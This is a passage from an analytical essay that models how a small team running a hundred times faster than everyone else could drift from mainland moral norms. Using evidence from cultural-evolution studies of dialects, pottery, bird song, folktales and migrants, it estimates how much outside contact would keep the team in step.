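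Which majority the members follow matters as much as how strongly they follow it. The rule assumes that they follow the majority of their colleagues. If they followed the majority of humanity instead, conformity would itself do much to keep them in step with everyone else, and a member who learned that nine people in ten condemned some practice would be more inclined to condemn it too. In the simulations in *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning*, people in a small group who sampled everyone gained nothing from conformity when the larger group faced different problems, because the majority's answer was wrong for them. When both groups needed the same answer, conformity benefited everyone. Members might therefore reasonably follow the outside majority on whether to keep a promise, but not on how long to wait for a reply.

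## When outsiders are ignored, distrusted or resisted

The contact share m counts adoptions, but organisers control only exposure, meaning the people team members meet and the outside writing that reaches the team. The exposure a team needs therefore depends on how much weight its members give to outsiders, which may fall as the team drifts away.

### From exposure to adoption

Suppose a share e of everything members hear about a question comes from outsiders, and the rest comes from colleagues. Suppose also that a member who hears an outsider's answer is w times as likely to adopt it as one heard from a colleague. Outsiders then supply ew adoptions for every 1 − e that colleagues supply, so

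m = ew / (ew + 1 − e)

Solving for e gives the exposure needed to reach a given contact share:

e = m / [m + w(1 − m)]

If members trust outsiders as much as colleagues, w is 1 and exposure equals contact. A team of twenty needs 17% contact to offset chance. If an outsider's view carries a quarter of the weight of a colleague's, outsiders must make up 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.25 × 0.83), or about 45%, of all exposure to reach that level. The table also gives the exposure needed for 32% contact, the more likely requirement when members renew their opinions at different times.

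| Weight of an outsider's view (w) | Exposure for 17% contact | Exposure for 32% contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 1 | 17% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 45% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 82% |

If a team gives outsiders' views a low but constant weight, it just needs more contact to stay in step. A weight that falls as the team diverges is more dangerous, because each loss of influence allows more divergence, which reduces the influence further.

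### Influence that needs something in common

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the best-known model of this kind in 1997. He placed people at fixed points on a grid and gave each a list of cultural features, such as language or religion, with several possible variants of each. At every step, one person considers one neighbour, and the chance that they interact is the share of features they agree on. If they interact, the person copies the neighbour's variant of one feature they differ on. With five features, neighbours who agree on three interact 60% of the time, and neighbours who agree on none never interact.

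In Axelrod's model, every interaction makes two people more alike, yet the grid can end up divided. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that the model always reaches a permanent state in which any two neighbours agree on everything or on nothing.

If w equals the share of features in common, 30% exposure gives the team about 26% contact when its members agree with outsiders on four features out of five, 8% when they agree on one, and none when they agree on nothing. A complete break is unlikely for real people, who have thousands of habits in common, and Axelrod found that differences survive less often when there are more features. A team that started in step would also stay in step under his rule alone, since nothing in the model makes similar people different.

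Random changes cause a deeper problem for the model. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues let the grid settle, changed one feature of one person at random, let it settle again, and repeated the cycle. The differences disappeared because a random change sometimes gave two people with nothing in common a shared feature, after which they could influence each other until they agreed on everything. The differences in Axelrod's model are therefore permanent only if nobody ever changes at random.

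More frequent changes have the opposite effect, because new differences appear before the old ones have spread or died out. Klemm and colleagues estimated that in a population of N people the effect reverses at about one random change in every N ln N steps, or one in 92,000 for 10,000 people. They got the same pattern when people copied their neighbours regardless of what they had in common, so the similarity rule contributed little to the long-run result.

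*Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (Flache and Macy, 2008) confirmed that the range of error rates between uniformity and disorder is narrow. With 10,000 people and one error per 100,000 opportunities, the largest uniform region covered 91% of the grid. At five errors per 100,000 it covered 44%, and at twenty it averaged about four people. The errors included mistakes about who was similar as well as random changes of habit.

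Their reply to the objection was that people respond to several neighbours at once. In their version, the probability that a neighbour influences someone equals the share of features the two have in common, and the person adopts the most common variant among the influential neighbours. Someone who picks up a foreign habit by accident soon gives it up, because most of those neighbours don't share it. Under this rule, grids of 1,024 and 10,000 people stayed divided at every error rate tested, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Running the larger grid ten times longer increased the average size of its largest region only from about 274 people to 296. The published version, *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), concludes that differences may last because groups discourage experiment and innovation.

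This version is closer to the team's situation, since twenty people who live together hear from one another constantly. If one member became interested in an outside view, the rest could outvote it before it spread. Flache and Macy also describe a reply by Centola and colleagues, who let people drop contacts they had nothing in common with. The network then broke into islands of identical people. A team whose members chose their own reading could cut itself off in the same way.

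Neither reply settles what happens when opinions vary by degree. Flache and Macy found in an earlier paper, *What sustains stable cultural diversity and what undermines it?*, that such opinions remove the lasting cultural differences in Axelrod's model even without random changes, because they give people enough in common to keep influencing each other. Differences returned when people ignored views too far from their own, but only if there were few possible positions, errors were rare and tolerance was narrow.

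### Views too far away to count

Modellers call that last assumption bounded confidence. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000) gave every person a position between 0 and 1 and let random pairs meet. If their positions x and x′ differ by less than a threshold d, each person moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

x → x + μ(x′ − x)

If the difference is larger, neither person changes their view. Deffuant and colleagues suggest that people might not bother to discuss a view far from their own because they don't understand it, have conflicting interests or face social pressure.

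In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues report that everyone converges on one position when the threshold d is above about 0.3. Below that, the population splits into roughly 1/(2d) groups, so a threshold of 0.2 usually produces two. At the start, positions are spread evenly, so a chain of people with similar views connects any two individuals. As people gather around the most popular positions, the positions in between empty and the chain breaks.

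Random changes don't always reunite the groups. In *The role of noise and initial conditions in the asymptotic solution* (2012), a little noise merged two groups when the threshold was above 0.31. With a lower threshold, merging took so long that the groups stayed apart, and noise could even split a population that had started in agreement.

The exposure formula shows how a falling weight on outsiders could affect the team. Suppose surveyors ask people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how wrong it is to act without consulting those affected. The team's own experience lowers its average rating by 0.25 points in each renewal period, while the mainland's average stays the same. Outsiders supply 30% of exposure. Their weight falls steadily from 1 when the two averages match to zero when they are four points apart.

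| Gap in points | Weight (w) | Contact share (m) | Points that contact removes per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 24% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10% | 0.29 |
| 3.5 | 0.125 | 5% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The gap settles at about one point, where contact removes as much as experience adds. Beyond about 3.2 points, contact removes less than the 0.25 points that experience adds each period, so the gap keeps growing until contact has no effect. If the team lost all contact for eight renewal periods, the gap would reach about 3.0 and slowly shrink once contact resumed. After nine periods it would reach 3.3, and the same 30% exposure would never close it. For a trait that members renew every two years, at a hundredfold speed-up, eight periods would last 58 calendar days and nine would last 66.

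At a gap of 3.5 points, exposure would have to exceed 38% to stop the gap growing. These numbers are only illustrative, but a gap like this can always grow too large for contact to close if the weight given to outsiders falls to zero. If that weight stayed at 1, contact would remove 30% of any gap, however large.

The threshold may also shrink. Weisbuch and colleagues modelled people who become surer of themselves with every exchange. By their approximation, someone who gives their own opinion nine times the weight of each new one would halve their threshold after about fourteen changes of opinion. In one simulation, people began with a threshold wide enough for consensus, but most ended in two groups, with opinions at about 0.42 and 0.60. Because the shrinkage depends on the number of exchanges, a fast team could go through fourteen before outsiders had sent their first reply.

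A few tolerant people can undo a split if their tolerance lasts. Weisbuch and colleagues gave 192 people a threshold of 0.2 and eight people a threshold of 0.4. Two groups formed, but the eight stayed between them and kept exchanging views with both, and the groups merged after about sixty steps per person. Eight people in 200 is a similar proportion to one open-minded member in a team of twenty.

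### Whether people ignore distant views

Experiments give mixed support for bounded confidence. In an experiment described in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022), people answered general-knowledge questions with a number, then saw another person's answer and how confident that person was. Some kept their own answer, some moved halfway and some adopted the other answer, depending on the two people's relative confidence as well as the distance between their answers. The review *Opinion dynamics* cites a similar experiment in which the choice depended on differences in confidence rather than in opinion. But in another experiment, about the redistribution of wealth, people who felt closer to their discussion partner moved closer to that partner's view.

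Even researchers who use the sharp cut-off regard it as a simplification. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) fitted a smoother version to several data sets and found that influence rose with distance in one of them. General-knowledge questions may be a poor guide here, because people have less reason to defend a guess about a number than a moral opinion.

The evidence that disagreement drives people further apart is weaker. *The consequences of hesitation* (2021) modified Axelrod's model so that the more two people differ, the more likely they are to lose a point of agreement when they meet. But according to *Opinion dynamics*, experiments have found no reliable effect of this kind from difference of opinion alone or from disliking the source. A follow-up found weak signs of it when strong disagreement and ideological difference occurred together. Organisers have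 more reason to expect a distant team to ignore outsiders than to do the opposite of what they advise.

### Markers of who belongs

Members can decide whom to copy without comparing opinions, because they can recognise insiders by an accent or a turn of phrase. In 2003 the anthropologist Richard McElreath, with Boyd and Richerson, modelled how such markers could arise. People in their model do better when they deal with someone who follows the same norm, as when two traders both expect to split costs equally. If a visible sign happens to be slightly more common among people with one norm, those people do better by dealing with others who have the sign. People then copy successful individuals, who tend to have both the norm and the sign, so the two become more closely associated. Groups can stay distinct in this way even when people mix.

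Such boundaries often appear in the speech of groups that live close together. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, white speakers in Charleston, South Carolina, have been pronouncing the vowels in "goose" and "goat" further forward in the mouth, while most African American speakers there have done so less or not at all.

The team's jargon would be harmless in itself, but it could become a marker of membership and lead the team to give outsiders less weight on every topic, including those on which the team and the mainland still agree. If that weight, w, fell from 0.5 to 0.25, 29% exposure would supply about 9% contact instead of 17%. Mesoudi found that conformity within a group weakens when people prefer those who already agree with them, but in a team that preference would also keep outside views out.

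### Vowels on Martha's Vineyard

In 1961 the linguist William Labov interviewed 69 natives of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts that fills with visitors every summer. Some islanders began the vowels in words such as "right" and "house" with the tongue higher and closer to the centre of the mouth than mainlanders did. Labov graded each of these vowels from 0 to 3, averaged each speaker's grades and multiplied by 100.

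For the vowel in "right", Labov's index of the island pronunciation averaged 63 among the 40 people he judged to feel positively about the island, 32 among the 19 he judged neutral, and 9 among the six he judged negative. The pronunciation was an old one that younger people were taking up again, and it was strongest between the ages of about 30 and 45. The Christian Science Monitor's *Studying the changes in how we speak* reports that the heaviest users were young men in traditional work such as fishing. According to The MV Times, a local newspaper, Labov thought they were unconsciously resisting the changes around them.

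In Labov's study of Martha's Vineyard, the islanders heard plenty of mainland speech, and those most attached to the island sounded least like mainlanders. But the study doesn't establish that resentment caused the difference. Labov judged people's attitudes from his own interviews, he classed only six people as negative about the island, and islanders who planned to leave had a practical reason to sound like mainlanders.

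Later studies disagree. *The /ay/ diphthong in a Martha's Vineyard community* (2003), based on new recordings from one part of the island, found that fishermen no longer stood apart from their neighbours. In 2007, Pope, Meyerhoff and Ladd closely replicated Labov's methods and again found that the island vowels were linked to attachment to the island. The magazine The Cultural Me mentions later work that found the same link, and adds that residents still worry about tourism. The studies could differ because of their choice of speakers or their methods. The link between vowels and attachment has reasonable support, but it may not hold everywhere on the island or at all times.

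*Phonetic Imitation from an Individual-Difference Perspective* describes an experiment in Wales that gives more direct evidence of resistance. Bourhis and Giles had an outsider question whether the Welsh language had any use in modern times. Adults committed to Welsh culture replied with a stronger Welsh accent, while those with a more practical view of the language tended to shift towards the outsider's speech. In the exposure formula, the first group gave the outsider a negative weight, so no amount of exposure to such a person would supply the contact the team needs. If outsiders mocked the team's habit of not waiting for replies, its members might become proud of it.

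### Painted containers on the Great Plains

One group can also treat outside influence differently for different traits. In *Differing patterns of material culture intergroup variation on the high plains*, Lycett (2015) compared parfleches (containers of folded rawhide) and decorated moccasins made by Native American craftswomen on the western Great Plains after European contact. If neighbours simply copied one another, groups that lived further apart would differ more. Lycett used that as the baseline and also examined whether related languages, or alliance and hostility between tribes, explained the patterns.

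Parfleche decoration followed patterns of alliance and hostility, which Lycett attributes to the parfleches' potential as visible signals. Moccasin decoration showed a different pattern, although women in the same communities made both. Lycett concludes that the two crafts differed in how far people copied one another and in what they preferred to copy.

These communities don't give outsiders the same weight on every trait, so anyone surveying the team would have to estimate w separately for each protected trait. It would be hard to predict from visibility alone which traits would become signals, since moccasins are visible too.

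### What organisers can do

If members give outsiders' views little weight, organisers could increase exposure to those views, but field experiments suggest that exposure alone does little. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that showed users less from politically like-minded sources and didn't make their attitudes less polarised. It ran for three months around the 2020 American election, when the platforms' owner had special measures against misinformation, so the result may not hold at other times. In another experiment, a bot showed conservatives on Twitter posts from the other side, and their political positions could become more extreme.

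The evidence is stronger for conversation than for passive exposure. In a British experiment, people discussed immigration over video calls. Hostility towards the other side fell after discussions in politically mixed groups and rose in like-minded groups, where opinions also became more extreme. In the experiment on wealth redistribution, long discussions narrowed the gap between opinions but short texts did not. The team would therefore probably gain more from a few long discussions with outsiders than from a daily digest of outsiders' opinions.

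Some evidence also supports choosing outsiders who have standing in the team. When bots replied to people who had posted racist messages on Twitter, the effect depended on the replying account's profile. Research on social influence has found that people such as teachers have more influence than students. An outsider without much standing could still help by disagreeing openly, because in Solomon Asch's experiments a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence.

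The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice best when groups meet as equals and pursue common goals. A 2006 review of more than 500 studies, by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, found that contact usually reduces prejudice, and does so more under Allport's conditions, though these aren't essential. In field experiments in schools, contact between ethnic groups also led to more liking and respect. But these studies measured how people felt about one another. Members who liked the outsiders would probably give their opinions more weight, but they could like a colleague without adopting that colleague's view of promises.

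The case for early and steady contact rests mostly on models. If the weight a group gives outsiders falls with their distance from the group, or if its tolerance shrinks with every exchange, the first months matter most and the effects of a long interruption could be hard to repair. An experiment on how hashtags spread on Twitter gives some reason to use several outsiders at once, because a threshold model fitted users' adoption of a hashtag better than a model in which each exposure had a separate chance of leading to adoption.

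Organisers can check whether any of this works by rearranging the exposure formula to estimate the weight:

w = m(1 − e) / [e(1 − m)]

To estimate w, organisers would need records of what members read, whom they consulted and which answers they then adopted. If outsiders supplied 30% of exposure and 10% of adoptions, w would be about 0.26. Organisers could treat a fall in w as an early warning, while the gap was still small enough for contact to close.

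## Checking the models against real populations

Researchers studying real populations rarely have records of who copied whom. They usually have only the results, such as broken pots or recorded songs, and must estimate from these how much the groups copied from one another. If they assume the island model to make that estimate, they can't then use the estimate to test the model. A good test needs separate evidence of contact, or a pattern that random copying would produce but other kinds of copying would not.

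### Decorated pots in Illinois

Archaeologists often take similar decoration on pots as a sign that communities were in contact. *Stylistic Variation in Evolutionary Perspective* (Neiman 1995) calculates how similar the pots of different groups should be at a given rate of copying between them. Neiman applied the result to Illinois pottery from the Woodland period, which ran from about 1000 BC to AD 1000. He treated the decoration as neutral, since the pattern on a pot's rim doesn't affect how well it cooks.

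The derivation starts with a single group of N people who copy one another at random and invent an entirely new motif with probability u. Kandler and Crema's *Analysing Cultural Frequency Data* gives the standard result that two of them use the same motif with probability of about 1/(1 + 2Nu). For 500 people who invent 0.5% of their motifs, that is one in six. The reasoning is the same as for Ana's and Ben's chains of copying, except that a chain now ends at an inventor instead of an outsider.

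With several villages, a chain can also cross from one to another. Two chains that begin in the same village may part before they meet, and two that begin in different villages can meet only after one has crossed over. Solving for both cases gives the chance that two pots match within a village and between villages. A common measure of the distance between two assemblages (the collections of pots from two sites) takes the difference in each motif's share, squares it, and adds up the squares. It depends only on those chances:

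distance = match within village 1 + match within village 2 − 2 × match between villages

The table gives the results for ten villages that invent 1% of their motifs and copy a certain share from the other nine.

| Potters per village | Contact share | Match within a village | Match between villages | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 35% | 3% | 0.64 |
| 50 | 5% | 20% | 7% | 0.26 |
| 200 | 1% | 12% | 1% | 0.21 |

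The first two rows differ only in contact. More contact makes decoration more varied within each village and more alike between villages. Neiman used this pattern to infer that copying between groups in Illinois was low in the Early Woodland, peaked in the Middle Woodland and fell again in the Late Woodland.

His conclusion reversed that of the archaeologist David Braun, who had taken the declining variety of decoration in later centuries as a sign that communities were becoming more closely integrated. Under random copying, declining variety within each village suggests that fewer motifs were arriving from elsewhere. Growing agreement within a team might likewise be mistaken for a sign that the team is well connected to other groups.

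Some separate evidence supports the Middle Woodland peak. Communities of that time moved copper, sea shells and obsidian over long distances, in what archaeologists call the Hopewell interaction sphere. This trade makes heavy contact more believable, though it doesn't prove that potters copied one another.

Population growth could produce a similar pattern, as the bottom row of the table shows. With four times as many potters and no extra contact, decoration again becomes more varied within villages and the distance between villages falls. The two explanations differ in how often pots from different villages match, relative to pots from the same village. This ratio stays at about a tenth when the villages grow but rises to about a third when contact increases.

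A doctoral dissertation, *Middle and late woodland period cultural transmission, residential mobility, and aggregation*, applied the same kind of inference to pottery made between 200 BC and AD 1000 in the lower Chattahoochee and Apalachicola valley and on the nearby Gulf Coast. Decoration was especially varied in about AD 200–370 and 700–810, which the dissertation interprets as periods of more copying between groups. But the differences between assemblages did not change as expected. The dissertation suggests that this is because groups moved more often between about 370 and 700, and two of the three driest spells in climate records fall near the supposed increases in movement. This explanation may be right, but it was proposed after the prediction had failed, so it needs to be tested on other data.

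### Deposits that mix many years

The island model describes what people are doing at one moment, but a rubbish heap can contain several generations of broken pots. Archaeologists call this mixing time-averaging. Madsen (2012) simulated it in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* by letting people copy at random and then pooling their output over periods of different lengths.

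Pooling over long periods made a collection appear to have too many motifs, in proportions that were too even. Standard tests then often rejected random copying, even though the simulated people had done nothing else. Estimates of how often people invent were biased even without pooling, and pooling made them much worse. The effect of pooling depended on how long a collection took to build up compared with how long a typical motif lasted.

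Suppose two isolated villages each use one motif at a time, replace it every 25 years, and never share a motif. The distance between them is always 2, the maximum. If each village's heap covers a century, it holds four motifs in equal shares, and the distance between the heaps is only 0.5. Each heap also looks four times as varied as the village ever was. An archaeologist might mistake this combination of variety and similarity for evidence of contact.

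The error can be worse when potters choose from a short list of patterns. If two villages used the same four motifs in a different order, their heaps could be identical even though the villages never used the same motif at the same time. Surveyors would have the same problem if they pooled a calendar year of statements from a team running a hundred times faster, because they would be mixing a century of opinions.

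According to Madsen, Neiman examined in his 1990 dissertation how collections are affected when people throw away some kinds of pot faster than others, and concluded that the neutral predictions still applied. Pooling many years of material in one collection is a different problem. In *Cultural transmission and diversity in time-averaged assemblages*, Premo tested several methods on simulated collections, and all but one failed to recognise random copying when the mixing was moderate or severe. The exception compares how common the different variants are, and Premo was unsure whether it could detect weak preferences in real collections.

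Later simulations examined the differences between groups directly. Premo and Režek (2024), in *Modeling Cultural Transmission in Structured Populations*, modelled toolmakers who learned in one of four ways, including random copying and conformity, and built up collections over 1,000 and 10,000 time steps. Mixing affected the differences between collections differently for each kind of learning. Premo (2022), in *How Cultural Evolutionary Forces Affect Regional Variation in Structured Populations*, reports that groups can stay fairly similar without conformity, even when completely isolated. This weakens archaeologists' case that small differences between collections of early stone tools are evidence that toolmakers followed the majority.

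### What a good fit establishes

Random copying explains some pottery but not all of it. In *Ceramic Style Change and Neutral Evolution*, Shennan and Wilkinson found that the model did not match changes in the decoration of pottery from early farming communities in central Europe. A preference for new motifs in the later phases seemed a better explanation. In *Vessels and villages*, Kohler, VanBuskirk and Ruscavage-Barz found signs of conformity on the Pajarito Plateau in New Mexico, where people had begun to gather in larger villages. They link the conformity to a growing emphasis on cooperation within the group.

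People may not be copying at random even when a random-copying model fits the data. Madsen notes that if some members follow the majority and others seek novelty, their effects can cancel out, so the overall shares look like the result of random copying. Organisers therefore could not conclude from such a pattern that every member was indifferent to what colleagues thought.

Missing data can have the same effect. Kandler and Crema describe a 2017 study of first names in southern Australia, in which random copying failed to explain the complete records. When the researchers left out every name given to fewer than five children, random copying appeared to fit. The evidence against it was in the rare names, and excavators are most likely to miss rare motifs. A team survey would have a similar problem if it combined all unusual answers under "other".

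### Chaffinch songs on the Atlantic islands

Young chaffinches learn their songs by listening to other birds, so their songs can drift as human customs do. In the 1990s Alejandro Lynch and Allan Baker used the geneticists' models to study chaffinches in the Azores, Madeira and the Canaries, and in Morocco and Iberia. They defined a variant as any syllable, or series of linked syllables, that birds could pass on, and compared the variants' frequencies within and between populations.

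Within most populations, the frequencies were consistent with a balance between copying errors, exchange with other populations and chance. Songs differed more between islands in the Canaries than in the Azores, although the Canaries are closer together on average. Lynch and Baker attributed this to less exchange, smaller populations and past periods when few birds were alive. They inferred a good deal of exchange in the Azores, but songs there still differed significantly between islands.

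Bentley, Caiado and Ormerod, in *Effects of memory on spatial heterogeneity in neutrally transmitted culture*, summarise the Azores result as showing that drift explains the differences better than migration does. Lynch later argues that new song variants appear so often that normal exchange between populations is too low to prevent divergence.

For two large populations that invent new variants at the same rate, songs from different islands match about m/(m + u) times as often as songs from the same island, where m is the contact rate and u is the invention rate. The same fraction gave the share of a team's answers that came from outside, so a ratio of 90% again requires a contact rate nine times the invention rate. If birds alter 0.1% of the songs they learn, the required contact rate is 0.9%, but if they alter 10%, it is 90%. Lynch and Baker considered error rates across this range, so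 a few migrants per generation could be enough to keep one trait in step while having almost no effect on another.

Nobody tracked the birds' movements between the islands over generations, so the amount of exchange is inferred from the songs. Anyone who preferred another explanation, such as different preferences among the listeners, would want separate evidence about contact.

According to Bentley and colleagues, elements of the songs that male warblers in Massachusetts use against rival males were consistent with drift, but elements of their courtship songs were not, because females selected some of them. One population can therefore show a neutral pattern in one trait and a biased pattern in another. Lynch also expects preferences to become stronger when birds settle somewhere with different acoustics, since songs that once carried equally well may no longer do so. Similarly, a norm that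 made no difference at ordinary speed could become an advantage or a nuisance in a fast team.

*The progressive loss of syntactical structure in bird song* (2013) examined syllables and their order separately in twelve island and mainland chaffinch populations. The variety of syllables differed moderately between populations, though living on an island did not predict it. But the rules for ordering syllables weakened step by step as chaffinches colonised one island after another, possibly because a few birds founded each new population. A survey of the syllables alone would have missed this loss. By analogy, a team could keep most of the wider group's individual opinions while losing its usual ways of weighing them against each other, and a list of yes-or-no questions might not reveal this.

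### One folktale and thirty-one peoples

Mesoudi cites an F of 0.09 for a folktale, which comes from a 2013 study by Robert Ross, Simon Greenhill and Quentin Atkinson. They compared about 700 versions of one European tale, in which a kind girl is rewarded and an unkind girl is punished, from 31 peoples distinguished by language and ethnic identity. The figure is close to the mean of 0.08 that Bell and colleagues found between neighbouring countries in the World Values Survey.

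In the formula for large groups, an F of 0.09 corresponds to about five outside adoptions per renewal period. Whitlock and McCauley warned against working backward from F in this way. Nobody recorded how often Europeans learned the tale from foreigners, and the formula assumes that all foreigners are equally likely sources.

Storytellers are more likely to hear a version from a neighbouring village than from the far end of the continent, so similarity should fall with distance even if group borders have no effect. Ross and colleagues therefore considered distance and group membership together, and found that each had its own effect. On average, versions told 10 kilometres apart in different groups were about as similar as versions told 100 kilometres apart in the same group. Both effects were stronger for the tale than for genes.

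Copying between neighbours would make places less alike the further apart they are. Bentley and colleagues describe a comparison of forests in Panama, Ecuador and Peru that found this pattern in tree species. The number of species that two plots shared fell fastest over the first three to five kilometres of distance between them, then more slowly out to 50 kilometres. A neutral model, in which any dead tree is replaced by the offspring of a random neighbour or occasionally by a new species, fitted the pattern well.

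Another simulation placed people in 100 locations arranged in a circle. When influence faded slowly with distance, the same variant became dominant everywhere. When it faded steeply, different variants dominated in different places. If newcomers copied choices from many earlier steps as well as the latest ones, distance had more effect on how much the places differed, and the rate of invention had less. A team with thorough records of its own past decisions might likewise keep its own habits for longer.

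The border effect needs another explanation, and at least two are possible. People who speak different languages have fewer conversations with each other, which reduces exposure. They may also take a foreigner's story less seriously or retell it less often, which reduces the weight w. The folktale data can't distinguish these causes. A team could address the first with more conversations, but for the second it would have to choose outsiders its members trust more. The effect may not come from language itself, since each group in the study shared much else as well.

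### Migrants and their descendants

In studies of migrants, researchers know roughly which values people began with and which values surround them. They can therefore measure how fast a small population's values move towards those of a much larger one, without having to infer contact from the outcome. The mainland must have this same effect on the team.

Mesoudi found that migrants rarely adopt all of their new country's values within one generation. Even the children of British Bangladeshi migrants had moved only about halfway towards local norms in collectivism (putting the group before the individual) and in how they explained other people's behaviour. In another study, people from non-Western countries who had settled in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where trust is high, were much less trusting than their neighbours.

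In the American study of four generations, 13 of 26 attitudes had moved at least halfway to local values by the second generation, and 23 had by the fourth. If the pull on each attitude were constant, the gap would shrink by the same fraction m in every generation, as in the island model, and we could work out a range for m.

| Number of attitudes | When the gap had at least halved | Pull per generation |
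|---|---|---|
| 13 | By the second generation | At least 50% |
| 10 | Between the second and the fourth | 21% to 50% |
| 3 | Not by the fourth | Below 21% |

To compare these figures with a team of twenty, suppose members renew an attitude every ten years and a generation lasts 25 years. The 17% contact needed per renewal period to offset chance then equals a pull of 37% per generation, and the more cautious 32% equals 62%. Between 13 and 23 of the American attitudes moved fast enough to meet the lower requirement, and at most 13 met the higher one. Migrants' children attend local schools, watch local television and often marry local people. If surroundings like these change some attitudes too slowly, a few hours of conversation with outsiders may well do no better.

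The comparison could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Much of the change in migrant families happened between parents and children, and the team has no children. First-generation migrants, usually defined as people who moved after the age of 14, tend to keep many of the values they grew up with. An adult team might therefore respond to the mainland more slowly than migrant families do. But the team's members also grew up on the mainland, so the same tendency would slow their drift away from it.

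The figures also describe averages of large populations, where chance has little effect. In a team of twenty, the same pull would have to work against random changes in every renewal period. Families who went back to their country of origin also disappear from later generations, which would probably make change look faster than it was. Descendants who no longer identify with that country may not turn up in surveys of its migrants, which would probably make change look slower.

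Nobody has established whether migrants change by following the majority or by adopting whatever benefits them. A migrant's daughter may take up a local attitude because her classmates hold it or because it helps her get a job. The difference matters for the team because the only majority near it would be its own members, and outsiders would have no jobs to offer.

### How close these cases come to the team

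None of these cases tests how moral values change in a group of twenty people who learn mainly from one another. The evidence from pots, songs and the folktale concerns mostly arbitrary traits that changed over many generations. The migrant study includes attitudes to morality, religion and government, but among large populations. Even Martha's Vineyard had several thousand residents when Labov visited.

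The model requires 17% to 32% outside contact for a team of twenty. This is similar to real migration rates: Mesoudi cites estimates from villages in Oxfordshire and the !Kung of southern Africa that between 10% and 33% of people leave their home community in their lifetime. However, villagers usually move to similar villages nearby, and the migration estimates are per lifetime, whereas the team's figure applies each time its members renew an attitude.

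Researchers could test the models more closely by surveying crews who spend the winter at Antarctic bases, where a few dozen people live together and organisers can record most messages from outside. Several months would be long enough to study changes in jokes, slang and working habits, but views on promises or punishment would probably change too little in that time to measure. A crew that knew it would soon be home might also hold on to outside norms more firmly than a team expecting a century together.

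No study can yet test the models on a group that lives at a different speed from its neighbours. The Illinois potters, Azores chaffinches and migrants' daughters all aged at the same rate as those they learned from, so a neighbour could answer a question or repeat a song while the learner was still deciding. In a team running a hundred times faster, the members could settle a question among themselves before an outsider's answer arrived.

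## Setting the contact rate for a team that runs faster than everyone else

A team that runs faster still needs the same share of its adoptions to come from outside in each renewal period. If it needs 18% at ordinary speed, it also needs 18% at a hundred times that speed. But its renewal periods are shorter, so it needs more adoptions from outside per calendar day.

### Which clock drift follows

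This conversion assumes that drift follows the time the team experiences. Members change their opinions by talking, reading and thinking, and minds that run a hundred times faster do all of these a hundred times faster. If members renew a trait every T years of their own time, then

length of a renewal period in calendar years = T / k

outside adoptions per calendar day = N × m × k / (365 × T)

The contact needed per calendar day therefore grows in proportion to k.

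Mainland opinion changes very slowly from the team's perspective. If support for some opinion rises by one percentage point a year among ordinary people, a team at k = 100 sees it rise by one point per century of the team's own time. Treating the mainland's share P as fixed is usually a simplification, but it is nearly accurate for a fast team, unless the team's own work changes what ordinary people think.

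The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about societies of emulations, discusses their culture in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He sees no reason to expect such minds to have very different natural rates of drift from ours, once one allows for the faster pace of everything they do. In another post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, he argues that over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technical and economic change. For a whole economy of fast minds, both ideas would predict the same rate of drift. Their predictions would differ for twenty fast minds in a slow economy, because the prices, laws and machines around the team would hardly change in a century of its own time. If culture tracks the economy, the team's culture might change much less than a century's worth in that time.

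Some opinions also change in response to events that happen in calendar time, such as an election or the death of a parent. The team would experience these a hundred times less often per experienced year. Its opinions could also change more slowly as its members age. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of emulations, Hanson argues that brains become inflexible with experience, so emulations would have to retire within a few centuries of their own time. These effects would lengthen the renewal period and reduce the need for contact. The calculations below leave them out, so in this respect they may overestimate how much contact the team needs.

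### Twenty members at a hundred times ordinary speed

If a team of twenty runs 100 times as fast as everyone else, and its members reconsider a moral question every five years of their own time, each renewal period lasts about 18 calendar days. The team goes through twenty of these periods in a calendar year.

With no contact, F after t periods is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^t. For twenty people over twenty periods, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. On a question that divides the mainland evenly, the team's share would typically differ from the mainland's by about 41 percentage points, including chance differences from the original selection. The team would therefore be close to unanimous on one side or the other. The same twenty people at ordinary speed would reach an F of only about 0.01 in the year.

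To set the contact share, organisers could work out the share each cause of divergence requires and use the largest. Chance requires 17% if F is to stay at 0.1. If members invent 2% of what they adopt, keeping 90% of the team's answers outside in origin requires 18%. A norm with an advantage of 0.1 requires 9%, as does mild conformity on a divided question. The largest is 18%, or 3.6 outside adoptions per renewal period, which at k = 100 means one every five calendar days.

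This is a minimum, because the causes reinforce one another. Suppose that nobody on the mainland accepts the norm of not waiting for slow outsiders, and that every team member who thinks the question through afresh arrives at it. With 2% invention, 18% contact and no advantage, about 10% of the team holds the norm in the long run. If the norm has an advantage of 0.2 and nobody reinvents it, 18% contact removes it entirely. With both invention and the advantage, about 24% of the team holds it, because members keep reintroducing it and colleagues then adopt it more readily than its rival. Getting back to 10% would take 30% contact, or one outside adoption every three days. Chance would widen the gap, and so would conformity once the norm had a majority. If members renew their opinions at different times, offsetting chance alone takes up to 32% contact.

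### From adoptions to hours

Even one adoption every five days could require the team to hear a lot of outside speech.

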